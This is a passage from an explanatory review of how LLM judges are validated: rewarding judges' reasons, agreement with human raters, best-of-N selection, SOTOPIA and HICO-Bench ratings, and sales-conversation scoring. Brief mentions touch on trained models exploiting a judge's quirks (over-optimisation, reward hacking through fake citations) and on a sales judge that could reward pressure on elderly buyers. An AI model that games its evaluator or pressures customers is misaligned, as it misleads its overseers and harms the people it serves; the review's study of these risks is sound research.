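At each size, the judge rewarded for its reasons trained the best chatbot. The other results in the table fit the theory less well. Rewarding only verdicts made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons worse but its chatbot slightly better, and made the 8-billion-parameter judge's reasons slightly better but its chatbot worse. Training with any judge in the table raised the chatbot's score above its starting value of 53.9, so poor reasons did not prevent useful training.

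Lai and colleagues report that accuracy barely predicts the chatbot's average and that the fidelity score predicts it almost perfectly. Those correlations include RRM-32B, whose chatbot collapsed. Recalculating them for just the six judges in the table changes the picture:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Fidelity, as reported | Accuracy, six judges | Fidelity, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
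| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still predicts better, but accuracy is no longer a poor predictor. With only six judges, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.98, so the gap on HelpSteer3 means little. Fidelity scores are probably the better guide, but the argument for ignoring accuracy depends mostly on RRM-32B.

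The two other groups also trained better chatbots with judges rewarded for their reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues' chatbot scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 62.0% when the judge was trained on verdicts alone. On the benchmark's other prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues had four language models compare their two chatbots' answers. The chatbot trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. The judges used to train the chatbots were much closer in accuracy, averaging 63.4% and 61.6% over seven benchmarks. The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its own scores.

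These results support rewarding reasons, but they don't show that reasons matter more than accuracy, because in both studies the judge with better reasons was also more accurate. The best comparison for separating the two comes from Lai and colleagues, who trained two 8-billion-parameter judges that differed only in whether their reasons were rewarded. The judges' accuracy was within a point on all three benchmarks, yet the chatbot trained with the judge that gave better reasons averaged 2.1 points higher. This suggests that reasons matter beyond accuracy, but the difference is small and comes from a single pair of judges, so confirming it would take several more pairs.

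One judge appears to have succeeded without being rewarded for its reasons. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of stories on professional screenwriters' preferences. It first copied about 1,400 rationales from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only its verdicts. The judge agreed with human judgements 68% of the time, and the researchers report that a story-writing model trained with it wrote better stories than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model had 72 billion parameters and extra training on a huge collection of stories, so the judge may explain only part of the result. Copying good rationales first may also have reduced the harm from not rewarding reasons.

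Developers can guard against over-optimisation by evaluating the trained model with a different judge. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to settle disputes between two parties with conflicting aims. During training, GPT-4o-mini scored each final plan from 0 to 5 on how much it would increase people's ability to understand, act and help one another. The stronger GPT-5.2 then compared plans from the trained and original models. It chose the trained model's plan about 60% of the time, excluding pairs where its choice depended on which plan came first. The gains therefore didn't depend entirely on the training judge's quirks.

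The two judges' scores were not very close, though. On a sample of 100 dialogues, they reportedly gave the same score to 28% and scores within one point of each other to 82%. The second figure is weak evidence of agreement because GPT-4o-mini had given 40 of those dialogues a 5, 40 a 4, 18 a 3 and two a 2. A judge that gave every dialogue a 4 would have matched GPT-4o-mini's score exactly on 40% and come within a point on 98%.

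Low agreement of this kind isn't necessarily harmful. GRPO only uses differences within a group of plans, so if GPT-5.2 were one point stricter throughout, the two judges would never agree exactly but would train the model identically. The judges do need to rank plans for the same dispute in the same way, but agreement figures pooled over different disputes don't show whether they would.

### Who decides which reasons are right

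Checking a judge's reasons depends on the reference reasons, and a model often writes those too. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, Gemini 3 Pro received the label first, with instructions to justify it, using minor points such as tone or formatting if it found no important difference. Gemini would therefore produce a reason even if the label was wrong or the pair was nearly tied. Such references are justifications written after the verdict, which is what critics accuse judges of producing.

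The results depend on how researchers do the comparison. When Wang, Wang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques with human ones, its share of correct verdicts with bad reasons was 26%. It was 12.4% on HelpSteer3 in Lai and colleagues' tests, where Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and compared the judges' rationales with them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of all the judges, at 5.6%, when it assessed its own rationales against its own references. Self-preference may explain some of that low score, but GPT-5 did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the method doesn't simply favour Google's models.

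Matching a judge's reasons to the reference seems less of a problem, although the results are still questionable if the reference is. When Wang, Liu and colleagues matched reasons with each of two quite different models, the rationale consistency scores were almost identical. Lai and colleagues had people check 53 of Gemini's decisions and found high agreement, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90.

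People can also prefer the same answer for different reasons. Lai and colleagues accept this but argue that it matters little in practice, because the strongest models nearly always mention the decisive reason in the reference. By the stricter measure of rationale consistency, even the best models recover only about 40% of the human reasons. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would recover. For a separate set of creative-writing pairs, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples and dropped 143 because the annotators disagreed.

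A more basic objection is that a written rationale may not have caused the verdict. *The Silent Judge* found that false labels could change a judge's choice without appearing in its explanation, although that judge wrote its explanation after choosing. A judge trained to produce human-sounding reasons could still choose by layout and then mention the refund. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

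The better chatbots are some evidence that the judge's reasons affect its verdicts. A chatbot in training gets only the verdicts, so a judge with better reasons but the same verdicts would train the same chatbot. The verdicts must therefore have improved, but the judge's training could have improved them without making them depend on the written reasons. A more direct test would be to replace the judge's reasons with opposite ones just before it gives its verdict. If it still chose Reply A after reading that A never mentions the refund, the written reasons would not have decided its choice.

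## Whether agreement with human raters shows that a judge is valid

Agreement with human raters is the most common test of a judge, and it makes the most sense for open-ended text. If a developer wants a chatbot whose answers people like, the judge should reproduce people's preferences. If most readers prefer one of two poems, it is hard to see what further fact could show that the judge should have picked the other.

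### The MT-Bench study

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and maths. They collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in following instructions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted its verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. Agreement on the first part of each question was as follows:

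| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random guessers | 50% | 33% |

A judge that usually sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 89.4% of people prefer the same answer in every pair. Two people then agree 0.894² + 0.106² = 81% of the time, as in the study, while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person 89.4% of the time. GPT-4's 85% falls between the two, so on this simple assumption it was a better guide to the majority view than a single person was. When the researchers showed GPT-4's judgement to labellers who had disagreed with it, the labellers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

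GPT-4 is now an old model, but the study's methods still matter because they affect how to read any agreement figure. The 85% covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. The rest include pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order, which are failures of the judge. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties hides most of the difference between judges:

| Judge | Agreement, ties left out | Share of votes this covers | Agreement, ties included |
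|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude v1 | 84% | 48% | 53% |

Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models that wrote the answers, from about 70% when their win rates were similar to nearly 100% when one was much better. A developer comparing two versions of the same support system is likely to see agreement closer to 70%.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

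An agreement rate assumes that each item has one right rating, usually the one most raters gave. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have several right ratings. A rater asked whether a reply is rude may find both "yes" and "no" defensible but have to pick one. The paper calls this forced choice and contrasts it with asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable.

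Forcing raters to choose one answer hides whether they found both defensible. Suppose raters must say whether a reply is rude, and those who find both answers defensible say "no" 80% of the time. If every rater finds both defensible, the votes split 80 to 20. Another reply could get the same split because 80% of raters are sure it is polite and 20% are sure it is rude. Guerdan and colleagues show that forced choices can reveal which answers raters considered reasonable only if the options cover every case, for example by including a "maybe" for raters who would accept both answers.

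This can change which judge looks best. Suppose people rate 100 replies, of which 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way, and the majority votes "no" on all 40.

| Judge | Right on clear replies | Matches the majority on ambiguous replies | Agreement | Indefensible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90% | 10 |
| Y | 58 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 58% | 2 |

Judge X agrees with the raters much more often but makes five times as many real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar problem when they used five commercial models to rate toxicity in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for ambiguity. That figure applies only to toxicity ratings on this dataset. A site that must publish or block each comment may also want a judge that resolves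 doubtful cases the way people do, in which case Judge X's 40 matches count in its favor.

Human ratings may also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that early studies of judges relied mainly on convergent validity, meaning correlation with an existing measure, and that this proves little if the existing measure is not valid. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found no shared practices and many undefined criteria. They also cite evidence that correlation can be artificially high when raters are very uncertain. Judges also often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. If good summaries tend to be both fluent and relevant, a judge asked to rate fluency could rate relevance instead, and its scores would still correlate with human ratings of fluency.

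### Agreement that a simple rule could match

A high agreement rate is sometimes easy to achieve. Suppose people check 50 replies to customers like the one with the broken lamp, and find that 44 confirm the refund. A judge that agrees with them on 48 scores 96%, but a program that always answers "yes" scores 88%. If the judge caught five of the six bad replies and wrongly flagged one good one, it disagreed with the program on six replies and was right about five of them. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant.

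The judge in this example is still useful, because it catches most of the bad replies and the program catches none. Reporting the two kinds of error separately shows this, while the 96% and the significance test do not. Testing more bad replies would give a more precise estimate of the share the judge catches.

A rule based only on a response's length can sometimes predict labels better than a judge does. Chen and colleagues, who tested judges on overreaching scientific claims, cite an example from a set of labels for checking judges' calibration. They think this happens when the way researchers produced an item determines both its label and its style. For instance, if the bad answers all came from a model that writes at length, length alone would identify them.

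Comparing a judge with the rate at which humans agree also requires more than one human rater. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses a judge with web search to check whether citations written by language models are real. The judge handles the cases that a database lookup could not confirm, because the lookup alone matched only 46% of labels in a hand-checked sample. A single annotator supplied the labels, so the paper cannot report how often two people would agree. It does report the direction of the judge's errors, which an agreement rate alone would not show. When the web search worked badly, the judge failed to confirm real works, so the measured rate of fake citations for that period is an upper limit.

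### Choosing the best of several answers

A judge can agree well with reference scores overall and still be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

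recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

The correlation across all answers was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. But it was only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average, so that only differences between answers to the same prompt counted. Recovery was 21%.

In a made-up example, a support system drafts three replies to each of three messages, and a judge scores the replies. When replies tie for the top score, the system picks one of them at random.

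| Message | Real quality of the drafts | Judge's scores | Quality of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 on average |
| Broken lamp | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 5 | 6 |
| Disputed warranty | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 2 |

Across all nine drafts, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with real quality, because both fall as the messages get harder. Among drafts answering the same message, the correlation is only 0.35. The drafts the judge chooses average 5.33, while random choice would average 5 and the best drafts average 6, so the judge recovers 33% of the possible gain over random choice. Its scores reflect that a warranty dispute is harder to answer well than a question about opening hours, but that does not help decide which reply to send to either one.

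In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers worked much better than having it score each one alone. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing from four, though, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. When Landesberg tested both methods on choosing from four answers with a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer alone.

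Including obviously bad answers makes a judge look better on every measure. When Landesberg added an unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart. MT-Bench's wide range of models probably raised GPT-4's agreement with human raters in the same way.

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

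| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation does better in these results than the paper's argument suggests. It ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while correlation within prompts swaps the second and third. A developer could have used overall correlation to choose well among these judges, but would have needed another measure to know how much the chosen judge would help.

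### Ranking whole systems

Landesberg accepts that an overall measure of agreement can be enough for ranking whole systems. A judge that is weak on single prompts can still rank systems correctly, because random mistakes average out. Suppose system A gives the better answer to every prompt, but the judge prefers it on only 55% of them. Over 1,000 prompts, A would win about 550 comparisons with a standard error of 16, so the judge would almost certainly rank it first. In the MT-Bench study, the win rates that GPT-4 gave the six models closely followed those that people gave them.

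But averaging, like voting over several judgements, does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers. High agreement on the validation pairs offers little protection against this bias if the answers in those pairs differ less in length than A's and B's answers do.

### Tests that don't rely on agreement alone

Several groups proposed additional tests in 2026. Usami and colleagues use a null test, in which a judge sees two identical answers and should call a tie. Two Qwen judges, each tested with a neutral and a strict prompt, named no winner in any of 102 such pairs. A judge that always calls a tie would also pass, so the researchers measured how often each judge chose the better of two different answers. The judges did so 82% and 87% of the time with the neutral prompt, and 59% and 79% with the strict one. With the strict prompt, neither judge met the researchers'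 standard of a lower confidence bound of at least 75%.

Averages can hide failures in this test as well. In a larger study of 485 questions, another judge met both standards overall with the strict prompt, but chose the better answer on only 58 of 154 pairs about following precise instructions.

Chen and colleagues, whose test changes one property of a text at a time, argue against combining stability and sensitivity into one score. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 for stability and 0 for sensitivity, while one that changes it after every edit scores 0 for stability and 1 for sensitivity. Both average 0.5 without assessing the quality in question. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues ask each for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts so that all the judges are about equally stable. The test still relies on human raters, but they judge whether one edit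 makes a claim go further than its evidence. People may agree on this more easily than on which of two answers is better, because the question is narrower.

Some statistics borrowed from educational testing can be calculated without human labels, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that they can mainly describe the material being judged. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a ten-point checklist and known correct verdicts, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. One of these statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people taking it, or here how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. Claude was wrong on 4.7% of checklist points, but on the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have seemed no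 more reliable than Claude.

A standardised version of the formula shows why the value was so low even with no mistakes. It depends only on the number of checklist points, K, and the average correlation between them, ρ:

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) = (10 × 0.098) / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52

Whether an answer satisfied one point on the checklist did little to predict whether it satisfied another, whoever did the checking. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu raised KR-20, a measure of reliability, from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied in quality. The reliability figure in the item response theory study also depends on how varied the samples are, which is a reason to doubt the conventional minimum of 0.7 that the study applied to judges. Zhu recommends reporting the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections instead. Claude was clearly too lenient, accepting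 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present.

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) address how researchers document judges. They point out that correlation with a reference captures only one aspect of validity. Their five cards contain 45 questions about the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the judge's set-up and its evaluation. Some are practical, such as which model version and prompt the researchers used. Others concern whose values the criteria embed, what harm wrong results could cause, and whether anyone should be measuring the quality at all. The cards would help readers notice when a judge validated on one task was used for another, but they set no standard that a judge must meet.

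### Judging investment rationales before returns are known

Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, combine several of these ideas to study judgments of investment decisions, where human agreement is a weak standard. An investor can read the rationale for a decision immediately, but the return may take years and depends partly on luck. Human experts don't know the return either and may favour a polished memo. The researchers therefore treat expert panels as another instrument that needs testing, and ask when the judges' scores are sound enough to report.

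In their experiment, four language models made 1,000 trading decisions from an hour of cryptocurrency prices, a portfolio and a set of limits, and wrote a rationale for each. Three judges from different companies scored the rationales from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Agreement between the judges, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, averaged 0.717. The researchers had decided in advance to report a ranking only if agreement reached 0.4. Agreement also reached that threshold on five of the six criteria, but was only 0.202 on whether a rationale respected the portfolio's limits.

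All three judges ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6's rationales first, and this result held without the Claude judge. The order of the other three models depended on the judge, so the researchers treat them as tied. With a single judge and no further checks, they could have published a full ranking without finding that part of it depended on the judge.

They also wrote 100 test rationales to see what the judges rewarded:

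| Rationales | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 |
| Short and correct | 1.54 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1.44 |

The judges gave low scores to confident nonsense, but they scored correct reasoning almost as low when it was brief. Strong agreement between the judges did not prevent this, because they shared a tendency to underrate brief reasoning.

Chang and colleagues attribute the short test rationales' low scores to a penalty on rationales below about 60 tokens, but their own data make this unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 84% of its ordinary rationales in under 60 tokens, and GPT-5.5 only 3%, yet the two models' average scores differed by 0.009 points. If being short lowered a score by 2.81 points, Gemini's average should have been more than two points lower than GPT-5.5's. The test rationales probably lacked something else that the criteria reward. For example, one criterion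 was how well a rationale handled uncertainty, and the researchers designed the short rationales in a way that ruled out hedging.

The wording of a criterion also affected the scores. The researchers replaced a vague description of the portfolio limits criterion with a requirement to show the arithmetic for cash, position size and borrowing. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 rationales, Qwen3 overtook Claude on that criterion. Claude's earlier lead had apparently come partly from discussing the limits at length without checking the numbers. The researchers do not claim that higher-scoring rationales lead to better returns.

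## Whether conversations that judges rate highly achieve their purpose

The judges in the investment study scored rationales before anyone knew the returns. Many conversations produce a result much sooner, such as a workable plan or a sale, so researchers can compare it with a judge's rating.

### Ratings of simulated conversations

Researchers often study social skill in SOTOPIA, a 2024 environment in which language models play characters with their own goals and secrets. A judge reads the finished conversation and rates each character on seven dimensions. Scores run from 0 to 10 for goal completion, believability and knowledge, from −5 to 5 for relationship and financial benefit, and from −10 to 0 for keeping secrets and following social rules. The argument for such ratings is that someone who reads the whole conversation can often see whether a character got what they wanted.

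Developers also train models on these ratings. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5's ratings as the reward, then used the closely related GPT-5-Chat to judge the trained model. A better score shows that the model produces conversations these judges rate highly, but not that its plans would work.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HICO-Bench to check the plans. In one example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Only Maya knows whether she can attend and what help she wants. Leo could warmly offer to take over, but that plan fails if Maya can present and only wants him to review a slide.

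The benchmark has 180 everyday scenarios, 30 for each of six kinds of coordination, including splitting a bill, finding a shared time slot and staying within one's authority. Each participant has a private card listing their conditions. After the conversation, each independently fills in a form describing the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks that the forms match, that the participants were right to agree, decline or refer the request to someone else, and that the terms satisfy both sides' private conditions. Kang and colleagues call this feasibility.

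Every scenario has two versions that differ in one private condition, and no plan is correct in both. In one pair, a business owner asks a consultant for an extra hour of review. The consultant can approve up to two hours in one version and none in the other, so the consultant should approve the request in the first and refer it to the agency's lead in the second.

Qwen3.8-Max then judges what Kang and colleagues call integrity, checking for uncorrected factual errors, repetition without progress, a form that contradicts the conversation, and stray formatting text in the dialogue. A conversation that passes both checks is a verified success.

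### High ratings and failed plans

Thirteen models each attempted 240 test tasks, always with the small model Qwen3-8B as their partner. Qwen3.8-Max also gave the SOTOPIA ratings. Of the 2,806 conversations that it rated 8 or higher for goal completion, 1,010 (36%) failed at least one of the two checks. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Goal score | Feasibility | Integrity | Verified success |
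|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 73.8% | 75.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% |

In the most extreme case, GPT-5.6 Luna has a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its rate of verified success is 30 points lower. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between goal score and verified success is 0.78, so goal scores put most models in roughly the right order.

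Goal scores are much less useful for judging single conversations, because 90% of all conversations scored 8 or higher. The failure rate was 36% among these and 40% among all conversations, so a high rating barely changes the chance that a plan works. A low rating is more informative, since 72% of the conversations without a score of at least 8 failed, including all 77 of Qwen3-8B's.

The 36% figure and the gap between Luna and Gemini both depend partly on the integrity judge. Luna's plans passed the program's check 13 points less often than Gemini's. The gap's other 17 points come from conversations that ended in a feasible plan but failed the judge's check. Such a plan might still serve its purpose. In one example, two people want the same table at times that don't overlap. Qwen3-8B wrongly said the times overlapped and its partner accepted this, but both then recorded bookings that worked.

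The integrity judge also makes mistakes. When two experts reviewed 48 conversations, they agreed with the program every time but with the judge only 82% of the time. A second judge, Kimi-K3, agreed with Qwen3.8-Max on 216 of 240 decisions. In the other 24, Kimi-K3 accepted a conversation that Qwen3.8-Max had rejected. Kimi-K3 reasoned at length and Qwen3.8-Max had its reasoning switched off, which may explain some of the difference.

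Most of the failures don't depend on the judge, though. Kang and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,010 conversations failed the program's check, but their other figures imply that at least 674 did, which is 24% of all highly rated conversations. The program rejected 899 of the 3,120 plans. At most 225 of those came from conversations without a goal score of at least 8, because only 225 such conversations failed either check.

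Even those 674 ratings may be right, because the goal score concerns one character's aims, while the program requires the plan to suit both participants. If Leo's goal was to be supportive, he may have achieved it with a plan that doesn't suit Maya.

All the participants are language models, and their partner is the weakest of the thirteen. No one carries out the agreed plan, so it has no outcome to check. A real Maya might notice the misunderstanding and phone Leo before the pitch.

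### Training on plans that work

Kang and colleagues also used the two checks to train Qwen3-8B. A conversation receives a reward of 0.8 for a feasible plan and 0.2 for integrity. This reward comes only at the end, so it doesn't show which turn was responsible for the result. Their method, Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), is meant to identify that turn by comparing the two versions of a scenario.

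After each turn, PaCPO asks the model what plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The program tests that tentative plan in both versions. Before Leo learns whether Maya can attend, he has no basis for different plans in the two versions, and a single plan can be right in only one of them. Once she tells him, he should have a different plan in each. The score after a turn is

0.25 × (own plan fits) + 0.10 × (own plan fits − other version's plan fits)

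Each term in brackets is 1 if the plan works in the version being scored and 0 if it doesn't. The second part counts only after the deciding fact is available in both conversations. A turn's reward is the change in this score since the previous turn. The last turn's reward is the final reward minus the total of the earlier turns' rewards.

Suppose Leo's first tentative plan happens to fit, which gives a score of 0.25. Maya then says whether she can attend, his plans for the two versions correctly differ, and the score rises to 0.35. If the conversation ends with the full reward of 1, its three turns receive 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, which still add up to 1. PaCPO therefore changes how much credit each turn gets without changing the total.

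The table compares PaCPO with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a learned prediction of the final reward as its baseline. GRPO and PPO both receive the whole reward at the last turn.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Feasibility | Integrity | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| PPO | 50.0% | 33.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 31.3% | 26.3% |
| PaCPO | 52.9% | 35.4% | 28.3% |

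PaCPO raised verified success from 49 to 68 of the 240 tasks. Feasibility rose by 3.3 points and integrity, the half of the check that a judge decides, rose by 9.6. The judges used in training and testing belong to the same model family, which may have contributed to the gain. PaCPO succeeded on five more tasks than GRPO, but each method was trained only once, so the difference could be chance. When each trained model played both roles, PaCPO averaged 28.3% over three repeats and PPO averaged 27.2%.

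The version with the highest verified success, 31.7%, was first trained to imitate conversations from a stronger model and then trained with PaCPO. Its goal score of 7.29 was the lowest of all the versions, including the untrained one.

### Real negotiations and sales

*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to negotiate room prices with hotels for an online travel agency. The agent's main reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences, and was adjusted up or down using a judge's score and fixed rules. In a test on 9,653 real conversations, the agent reached agreement on 25.3% of price requests, compared with 19.3% for the company's older system.

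A system trained partly on a judge's scores can therefore do well with real customers. But the two systems differed in much more than the judge, and Zeng and colleagues don't compare the judge's score for each conversation with its result. Much of the new system's success may also come from better opening lines, since hotels responded to 58.9% of them and to 46.7% of the old system's. Dividing the agreement rates by these response rates gives similar figures, 43% and 41%, but the comparison is rough because one rate counts price requests and the other counts calls.

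*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* does compare scores with results, which is what a test of criterion validity requires. On a large Chinese matchmaking platform, parents look for partners for their adult children, and consultants sell them a premium service for between ¥469 a month and ¥1,688 a year. The researchers sampled 60 conversations with human consultants, 25 of which had led to a verified payment. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about each conversation and then rated it from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions:

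| Dimension | Correlation with a sale | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 | 20% |
| Pacing | 0.354 | 20% |
| Empathy | 0.178 | 20% |
| Product accuracy | 0.156 | 10% |
| Handling objections | 0.143 | 15% |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 | 5% |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.018 | 10% |
| Weighted total | 0.272 | 100% |

Only the first two correlations remain statistically significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. Conversation length alone doesn't explain the association between pacing (judging when to press ahead and when to wait) and sales. With the number of messages held constant, each extra point for pacing went with about 3.2 times the odds of a sale (plausible range 1.4 to 7.2).

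The total score correlates less strongly with outcomes than either of the two best dimensions does. The paper calls the total equal-weighted, but the weights range from 5% to 20%. With equal weights, the correlation falls to 0.230, which is not statistically significant.

### Why a total can do worse than its best part

A simplified formula shows how a total can dilute a useful rating. Suppose two ratings have the same spread, their correlations with sales are a and b, and their correlation with each other is r. The correlation of their sum with sales is then

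(a + b) / √(2 + 2r)

If r is 0.5, adding the memory rating to the needs rating gives a correlation with sales of (0.368 + 0.018) / 1.73 = 0.22, well below the 0.368 for needs alone. This is because memory adds variation to the total but almost no information about sales. Adding pacing instead gives (0.368 + 0.354) / 1.73 = 0.42, which is higher than either alone. This calculation is simplified because it assumes a value for r and treats the study's rank correlations as ordinary ones.

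Overlap between the dimensions also affects the total. Extending the formula to all seven dimensions gives the observed 0.23 if their average correlation with one another is about 0.66. If they were uncorrelated, the total would reach 0.51, well above the best single dimension. The weak total may therefore mean that a general impression of each conversation influenced all of the judge's ratings.

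The researchers also tried weights based on their findings, with 40% for pacing and none for memory. This raised the correlation to 0.351, still slightly below that of the needs rating alone. They then chose weights using 45 of the conversations and tested them on the other 15, repeating this for four different groups of 15. The correlation averaged 0.294 with the chosen weights and 0.179 with equal weights, but the results varied widely between groups.

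### The misleading pilot and the limits of 60 conversations

In an earlier pilot with 14 conversations, those that led to a sale had a lower average score (2.48) than those that didn't (2.70). But the pilot mixed human consultants with an AI consultant. Humans made all three sales, and none of the ten AI conversations, which the researchers had selected for high engagement, led to one.

In the pilot, the AI consultant scored higher than the human consultants on memory (3.7 against 2.6) and lower on pacing (1.6 against 2.4). The pilot therefore mostly compared AI with human consultants. Only one conversation with a human consultant ended without a sale, so the pilot could hardly show whether higher scores went with sales among human consultants. The larger study used only human consultants, and conversations that led to a sale scored higher on average (2.82) than those that did not (2.46).

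Sixty conversations are too few to establish that the total score correlates less strongly with outcomes than needs, its best dimension. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be from 0.13 to 0.57 for needs and from 0.02 to 0.49 for the total, and the researchers didn't test the difference. For memory, the range is −0.24 to 0.28, so a modest association is still possible.

The sample also cannot show how often a highly rated conversation leads to a sale, because the researchers deliberately included many sales. Sales make up 42% of the sample but only 0.5% of the platform's 59,316 conversations. Even if a high pacing score tripled the odds of a sale, more than 98% of the platform's conversations with high pacing scores would end without one.

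The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. The judge read whole conversations, including the customers' replies, and a customer who already wants to buy can make a consultant look skilled. The judge may even have seen that the customer paid, since many of the platform's successful conversations continue after the purchase. The paper recommends scoring only the opening messages, which would be a fairer test.

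The paper attributes the result for memory to the rubric and not to the judge's accuracy, but nobody compared the judge's scores with human ones. Memory might matter for sales even though the judge's rating of it doesn't predict them.

A sale may also serve the platform better than the customer. Half of the "golden" conversations, the group from which the 25 sales came, showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. Some customers were elderly parents who bought on impulse late at night. A judge adjusted to predict only payments could reward the pressure that led to those purchases.

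### Learning and recovery

A tutoring session is meant to help the student learn, which a later test can measure. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Of these, 76 included evidence about the quality of teaching, or something stronger. Ten measured how much people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies were not designed to measure learning.

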